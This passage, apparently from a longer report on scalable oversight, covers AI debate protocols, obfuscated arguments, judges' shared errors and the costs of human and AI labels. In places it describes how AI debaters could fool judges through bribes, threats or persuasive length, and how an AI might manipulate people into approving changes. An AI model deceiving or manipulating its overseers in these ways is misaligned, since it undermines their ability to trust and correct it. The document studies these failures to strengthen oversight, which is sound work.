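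Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. If the computation has *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a computation of 1,048,576 steps, 20 bits identify the step and three more are enough to check it.

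The main theorem extends this to much harder problems:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \leq O(\log n)\}$$

Here *n* is the length of the input in bits. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with *n*, however long the computation takes. The suffix "/poly" allows the judge a limited set of extra instructions for each input length. Irving and colleagues had already shown that efficient debate can decide problems in PSPACE. The new theorem shows that a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can also decide these problems, but can't decide any outside PSPACE/poly.

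If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The judge must be able to reach every input bit, and each bit read can be 0 or 1, which determines where to look next. A judge who reads *q* bits can therefore reach fewer than 2^*q* places across all possible debates. For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is about 20, since 2¹⁹ is only 524,288. Allowing the judge to choose places at random lowers the bound by at most about three bits.

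Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. The upper bound grows with the size of the computation that checks the debate. If that computation has *n*³ steps, the bound is 63, which is still very few for an input as long as a short book.

But a debate with few queries can still take a lot of human time. In the cross-examination example, the judge uses most of the bits only to find the one step that needs checking. Checking that step takes an instant in a computer circuit, but in a research debate the judge might have to check whether an experiment had an adequate control group, which could take an expert all day. The measure also leaves out the length of the transcript, and the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. The count starts again with each new debate.

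Human judges may also need to read more than the theoretical minimum. In the human debates about short stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a central reason for judges' mistakes was that they ended the debate too early. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether debates between real language models would need so few queries and what happens when some queries ask people about their values.

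### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination works if Bob can find Alice's mistake. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a mistake, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage. Suppose Alice defends a faulty program with 100 claims about its parts, one of them false. If Bob must choose one claim for the judge to check and can't tell them apart, he will miss the false one 99 times in 100, and Alice will win. Barnes described this problem in 2020 after such arguments arose unplanned in debate experiments.

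One solution is to make Alice write out a complete argument that a person can check, including an explanation of every line of code. This protects Bob but gives up most of the time that debate was supposed to save. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different set of rules:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
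2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim. If Alice can't show that Bob is wrong, he wins.

Suppose Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so 99% is a fair estimate for her too. On average, she gains nothing by disputing any of them. Her argument needs all 100 claims to be true, so it fails even though Bob never found the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average this way with computing power comparable to Alice's.

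The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all 100 claims are true, but neither side can be sure of any of them. If each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. An honest Alice can be certain of winning only if she finds a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For a program, that could be a large set of overlapping tests, so that doubt about a few of them barely affects the conclusion.

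This bias is sensible when a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection, and perhaps people should distrust any argument that depends on so many uncertain steps. But the protocol would be of little use in a field where most good arguments are unstable, and nobody knows how common such arguments are in AI research. The theory is also still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem of their earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the wrong probabilities. The theorem shows that winning strategies exist, but ordinary training might not find them.

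### Errors that judges share

Even when a debater finds the flaw, the judge may not accept it. Early theory compared exploiting the judge's weaknesses to finding a bug. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that even a bribe or threat could work if the judge believed it, whether or not the debater could follow through. More ordinary weaknesses, such as a preference for long arguments, may be harder to notice.

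Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggested a partial remedy. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may name a set of questions on which he considers people unreliable and replace their answers with any he likes. The set can't be larger than

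$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x)=1\right]\leq\varepsilon$$

where *R(x)* = 1 means that Bob rejects people's answer to question *x*, and *μ* is the distribution of questions used to measure the fraction. With unlimited debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. If her case rests on one human judgement, Bob can reject it. If several independent judgements support her conclusion, she may still win.

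Bob couldn't write a list covering every possible question, so Irving would save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it about each question as it comes up. Testers would also try the copy on random questions to make sure it didn't reject too many.

*μ* is hard to choose. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of a million ordinary questions, an error rate of 1%. Trained debaters could steer every debate towards those 10,000, and the judges would be wrong every time. A developer could measure the error rate on the questions debaters actually ask, but would need correct answers to them. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set ε without such answers. Irving replied that expert teams with more time could check some of them. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. That would find the strictest setting at which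 the system is still useful, but this may not be strict enough.

A diverse jury is another possible remedy. The earlier arithmetic showed that a majority of three judges is more accurate than one judge if each is usually right and their errors are independent. The Condorcet jury theorem extends this reasoning to larger panels. But *Bridging Dependence* (2026) emphasises that errors judges share can reduce or even reverse the advantage.

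A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about the same for nine AI judges from seven model families, so using models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes.

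Diversity therefore helps a panel when its members make different errors, but people of different ages and politics might still share an error, such as preferring the longer argument. Liu and colleagues, whose detective debates showed that slanted rhetoric can shift human verdicts, cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries. Continual training makes those vulnerabilities more important, because a debater rewarded by a panel will gradually learn whatever persuades most of its members. Buhl and colleagues mention possible improvements, including choosing the right number and type of judges and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

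### What a true answer leaves open

A debate can also reach the truth and still go wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may reveal information they should have kept private. For example, a debater might tell the judge about the employee's medical history to win an argument about her resignation.

Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, makes a broader objection in his recorded talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). A debate judge can reward a model for following an instruction, but the user may have wanted something different from what she asked for. Michael calls this the specification gap. He rejects the argument, made by some people, that a reliably truthful AI would solve the whole problem because anyone could ask the AI what it ought to do and get a correct answer.

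Making the user the judge would help, but the debaters would need to know what she cares about to decide which arguments are relevant. For example, how long it usually takes to find a job in the employee's field matters more if she puts security before her health. Users differ, so no single debater can serve them all. A model trained to stand in for human judges would have to represent many different people, and could be wrong about people unlike those in its training data.

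She may also be mistaken about what she wants, or someone may have manipulated her into wanting it. Michael uses the term "idealization gap" for the difference between what she wants now and what she would want after ideal reflection. Nobody can consult her ideal self to close this gap. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the agent to questions without value judgements, but a consumer chatbot can't be restricted in that way.

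Michael proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. A person writes down what they want from an AI system, a second AI helps them reflect on the description and revise it, and the first AI then follows the new version. The process succeeds if the person looks back and considers the revised description better. When an audience member asked how anyone could know that it was better, Michael agreed that an AI might manipulate people into approving of the change. Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement has the same weakness. Michael answers that people are sometimes right when they say they now understand better what they wanted, and that researchers should look for the conditions in which they are right.

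## Costs, delays and ways to mix quick and deliberated labels

Reflection, debate and discussion take people's time, and developers pay for most of it. With a fixed budget, every deliberated judgement means fewer quick ones. Developers must also decide which answers are worth discussing, and whether a verdict will still be useful when it arrives.

### What each kind of label costs

Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10. A label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent, and clicks from users also cost almost nothing relative to human comparisons. He describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and at his prices for human comparisons it would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 of them. Developers tend to throw away more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the task.

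A simple label takes seconds. People in the farm-worker study described earlier needed about 16 seconds per recording, though two long chatbot answers would take longer to read. Judging an AI debate about COVID-19 took about 11 minutes, but in theory a judge could check far less of the transcript. Training on debate verdicts also uses extra computing power.

The best figures for expert labels come from *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which two experts classified tutors' remarks, for example as giving a hint or praising a pupil. Each expert labelled about 60 difficult remarks and explained every choice, which took around three hours, or three minutes per label. The same experts had previously met every week for six months to label remarks, argue over their differences and revise the rules. Each estimated afterwards that the project had taken about 300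 hours. They agreed on at least 4,032 labels, so each label took at most nine minutes of their combined time, and those hours also produced the rulebook. However, the estimate relies on the experts' memory and includes other work on the project.

Published prices for group decisions are hard to find, but wages give a rough idea of the cost. If five people discuss an answer for 45 minutes at $20 an hour, the decision costs $75, excluding recruitment and a moderator. A one-minute rating at the same wage costs about 33 cents, so one discussion costs as much as 225 quick ratings.

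### Verdicts on outdated answers

Suppose a panel needs four weeks to reach a verdict, and the developer updates the model every week. The panel discusses answers from version 1, but its verdict arrives when version 5 is in use. By then, the model may already ask the unhappy employee about her savings, but put the question below six paragraphs of caveats. Training on the verdict teaches the reward model to penalise an answer that the policy no longer gives, and does nothing to reduce the caveats.

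Developers want on-policy data because a reward model is more reliable on the kind of answers it has seen, and different models, as Lambert notes, write in different ways. Meta's experience, described earlier, suggests that a month can make a large difference. Starting a new panel every week would give the developer a steady supply of verdicts, but each would still be four weeks old.

Some products of a discussion stay useful longer than a choice between two answers. Lambert points out that example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't have to come from the current model, because developers use them to train a base model. A slow panel might therefore be more useful editing one good reply to the employee than comparing two old ones. Models now write better example answers than most people can, so the panel's main contribution would be deciding what the reply should recommend. The kind of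 written rule described earlier would also stay useful after the model changes.

### Correcting quick ratings with a deliberated sample

Another option is to keep collecting quick ratings and use a small sample of deliberated labels to measure how far off the quick ratings are.

A developer collects 100,000 quick ratings. Each compares a reply that recommends a step straight away (A) with one that asks questions first (B). At one minute each, the ratings take 1,667 hours. The developer then picks 500 of the comparisons at random and has five people discuss each one for 45 minutes, which takes 1,875 hours. Quick raters chose A 70% of the time, both overall and in the sample, but the panels often disagreed with them:

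| | Panel chose A | Panel chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rater chose A | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Quick rater chose B | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

The panels switched 16% of the comparisons from A to B and 4% from B to A. To estimate how often panels would choose A across all 100,000 comparisons, the developer adds the average change to the average quick rating:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(d_j - q_j) = 0.70 + (0.04 - 0.16) = 0.58$$

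Here *q* is 1 if the quick rater chose A and 0 otherwise, *d* likewise records the panel's choice, *N* is 100,000 and *n* is 500. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines many predictions with a few trusted measurements. The estimate is correct on average, though only in the sense that it matches what the panels would have decided. This holds however biased the quick ratings are, because the second term measures their bias.

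Ignoring the bias can be worse than having little data. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a confidence interval computed as if the predictions were correct missed the true value. In the invented example, the developer would report that people prefer A 70% of the time, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points, even though that figure is 12 points too high.

The standard error of the corrected estimate is

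$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.12^2}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The 0.20 is the share of comparisons that the panels switched in either direction. Using the 500 deliberated decisions alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the quick ratings improved the estimate only slightly.

The saving is small because quick ratings can correct only one source of sampling error. If the 500 comparisons happened to favour A more than usual, with quick raters choosing it 72% of the time, the developer would notice and adjust. But the developer can't tell from quick ratings whether the sample contains unusually many comparisons that the panels would overturn. That uncertainty, the second term in the formula, depends on the 500 discussions and accounts for nearly all of the standard error.

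Without quick ratings, the developer would need about 650 discussions to get the same precision. The 100,000 quick ratings therefore replaced about 150 discussions. Those discussions would have taken roughly 560 hours, while the ratings took 1,667 hours. The method is worthwhile if the developer already has the ratings from training, but not if it has to buy them for this purpose.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more flexible version, which multiplies each quick rating by a constant λ:

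$$\hat{p}_{\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(d_j - \lambda q_j)$$

With λ = 0 the quick ratings have no effect, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. The best value here is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. When quick ratings are plentiful, the best λ reduces the number of discussions needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between quick and deliberated choices. The correlation in the example is 0.59, so about 35% fewer discussions are needed. Halving the number of discussions would require a correlation of 0.71.

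Real savings may be smaller. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that uninformative predictions do not reduce the number of trusted labels a developer needs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that improvements are often small or negligible in practice, and that inaccurate predictions can make the result worse. This is discouraging for combining clicks with deliberation, because deliberation is most valuable when it often overturns the clicks, which is also when clicks poorly predict what a panel will decide.

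### When the gap depends on the question

The average correction of 12 points may not suit any particular kind of question. Suppose that 100 of the 500 comparisons concerned major decisions, such as resigning, and the rest were everyday requests. The same totals could conceal this pattern:

| | Quick raters chose A | Panels chose A | Quick rating minus 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major decisions (100) | 80% | 20% | 68% |
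| Everyday requests (400) | 67.5% | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| All (500) | 70% | 58% | 58% |

The corrected figure is accurate overall but wrong for both everyday questions and major decisions. It understates the popularity of everyday answers. For major decisions, it still shows a preference of about two to one for immediate action, which the panels rejected by four to one. A reward model trained to match these figures would still give higher scores to answers that advise people to resign.

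Separate corrections would fix this but would require more data. With 100 major decisions, the standard error of the measured gap is about 5 points. If the developer wanted corrections for 20 kinds of question, it would have only 25 discussions of each kind, which would give a standard error of nearly 9 points.

The corrections also go out of date. Once the model has learned to ask about money before recommending resignation, panels will probably object to fewer of its answers. If the developer kept subtracting 60 points from ratings of advice on major decisions, it would penalise the improved answers for a fault they no longer have.

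### Choosing which answers to discuss

In the invented example, 400 of the 500 panels confirmed the quick rater's choice, which took 1,500 hours. Panels could save this time by discussing only the answers they seem likely to overturn.

This kind of targeting can work well for ordinary human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) started with labels from GPT-4o and sent selected items to human annotators over several rounds. With people labelling 6% of the items in one dataset, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. In another, with 7% labelled by people, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Both gains exceed the share of labels that people could have changed, so the reward model presumably generalized from the corrections to other items. But the method was designed to reproduce ordinary human preferences, and deliberated decisions might be harder to predict from a few examples, especially when they depend on details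 such as the employee's bonus.

**Random audits.** Of these selection methods, only random sampling gives an unbiased average without further adjustment. But a random sample of clicks represents only the answers people clicked on, and most users may never press either button.

Random audits are also a costly way to check individual annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the expert had to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. Many comparisons are so close that two careful people would often disagree, so one disagreement with an expert is weak evidence of carelessness. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week and an expert has to recheck several hundred of them,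 the company could pay the expert to do the labelling instead.

They suggest giving annotators some of the same comparisons twice. If an annotator pays attention to a share *η* of the items, the chance that the two labels match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where *δ* allows for attentive people sometimes changing their minds. With *δ* = 0.1, someone who always pays attention will agree with themselves 95% of the time, and someone who guesses on a fifth of the items will do so 86% of the time. This finds careless raters cheaply. It can't find a rater who carefully and consistently prefers flattery, so it doesn't replace discussing some of the answers.

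**Disagreement.** A developer can instead send people the items on which raters or AI models disagree. He and colleagues had six models from different companies classify 6,595 remarks using the experts' earliest rulebook, and measured disagreement on each one with

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

where *p_c* is the share of models that chose label *c*. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if every model gives a different label. The experts labelled and explained some of the disputed cases, and another model used their reasons to revise the rulebook. Models following the new rulebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the rulebook that the experts had developed over six months.

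The experts had already finished the six-month project and knew the material well, and their earlier discussions produced the labels used in the test, so the result does not show that three hours of targeted work can replace 300 hours of discussion. The experiment also had no comparison group of randomly chosen cases, so the improvement may owe more to the written reasons than to the choice of cases. Still, the experiment suggests how to use experts' time once they understand a subject. Asking them to decide specific cases and explain why worked much better than asking them to edit rules that a model had drafted, which took time but achieved little.

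The main danger in selecting items by disagreement is missing the errors that every rater makes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Where the nine gave the same wrong label, the disagreement score would be zero and no person would see the item. Quick human raters can share errors too, as they did on the questions about where people had lived. Selecting by disagreement would also pick out many matters of taste, which discussion may not settle.

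The developer can also use model uncertainty to choose what the panel discusses, selecting comparisons for which the reward model predicts a probability near 0.5. This finds cases where another label could improve the reward model, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. A reward model that overrates flattery may give the flattering reply a 95% chance of winning, so the panel would never discuss that comparison. The selection also changes whenever the reward model does, which makes it hard to tell whether a smaller gap in the latest sample reflects better answers or different questions.

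**Stakes.** Selecting answers about health, money or work focuses discussion where a mistake would do most harm, whether or not raters are unsure. The resulting sample is a poor guide to everyday requests, and it will exaggerate the overall gap if panels object more often to advice on major decisions. The stakes can also be hard to recognise. If the employee asks only for a polite resignation letter, a classifier may label the request as writing help.

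A developer can correct for deliberate selection if it gives every comparison a known chance of being discussed. The average correction then becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{d_j-q_j}{\pi_j}$$

where *π_j* is the chance of selecting comparison *j*. Suppose that, out of the 100,000 invented comparisons, the developer discusses 400 of the 20,000 major decisions and 100 of the 80,000 everyday requests. A simple average of the results would give a gap of 48 points and an estimate that panels prefer A only 22% of the time. The weights treat each discussion of a major decision as standing for 50 comparisons and each discussion of an everyday request as standing for 800, and this restores the correct gap of 12 points.

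The weighted estimate is less precise overall, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. But the standard error for major decisions falls from about 5.3 points to 2.6, which may matter more to a developer worried about harmful advice. Weighting can't correct for items that have no chance of being selected, such as those on which all the raters agree. Reserving 100 of the 500 discussions for randomly chosen unanimous items would help. If 5% of unanimous items contained a shared error, the sample would include about five items with such errors.

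### Simulated discussions

Discussion would be far cheaper if AI models could predict what people would decide after talking. He and colleagues tested this on 336 remarks that their two experts had at first labelled differently. Two copies of GPT-4o each started with one expert's label and argued for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision 52.1% of the time, or 47.6% when the researchers gave each copy a persona based on an expert's doctoral thesis. If the experts nearly always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would do about as well.

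The models did worse without the experts' labels to start from. When two AI personas labelled the remarks themselves and disagreed, their debates reached the experts' decision only 21.8% of the time. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but a developer would need real deliberations to find out.

Simulated groups also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent started with one human participant's pre-discussion answer. In a comparison based on the answers people submitted, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did, but the gap in consensus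 was nearly the same when Shao matched the groups on participation. The agents' consensus did not track their accuracy, so it isn't a good reason for a developer to trust their answer.

Simulated participants may change their minds for reasons other than discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), AI agents with Korean personas changed position about as often when they couldn't see one another's messages as when they could. Reminding them of their starting positions sharply reduced the changes. The agents also failed to reproduce opinions from a real 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, even when given profiles of its participants. The paper suggests using simulated discussions to find arguments and perspectives. A developer could put those in a briefing for human panels, who would then spend less of their 45 minutes learning what the issues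 are.

### AI juries and debating judges

Instead of simulating a discussion, a developer could ask several AI judges for separate verdicts and count the votes, but the judges again make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that a panel of ten open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In one example, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below it.

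Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model on deliberately tricky comparisons. Five such votes are worth little more than one by the formula for effective votes given earlier. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

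Mixing different models may not help much either. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 items that one judge had got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of these items may have faulty reference labels, which only a careful human check would reveal.

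Laddha and colleagues found that debate made small judges less accurate in every configuration they tested. Three judges gave separate verdicts on whether an answer was correct, then criticised one another for up to five rounds. The best debating group was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for the same model judging alone. The best group made up of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. The judges had the correct answer and only had to compare it with a student's work, so discussion had little to add and could lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. In the training experiments described earlier, by contrast, a critic examined an answer for a judge who had no answer key.

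Yang and colleagues observed large improvements when they paired weak judges with strong ones, but the improvements don't show that debate works. Their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they didn't keep the logs needed to see how often this happened. The strong judge may also account for most of the improvement, since a small Qwen3 model paired with the stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%.

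AI verdicts can still be useful as the cheap labels in the correction formula, which only requires them to correlate with the panels' decisions. At less than a cent each, 100,000 AI labels would cost under $1,000, compared with about $33,000 for the same number of one-minute human ratings at $20 an hour. If the AI labels predicted the panels' decisions as well as the quick ratings did in the invented example, they would save as many discussions. The developer could check how well they predict those decisions on the 500 comparisons the panels already discussed.
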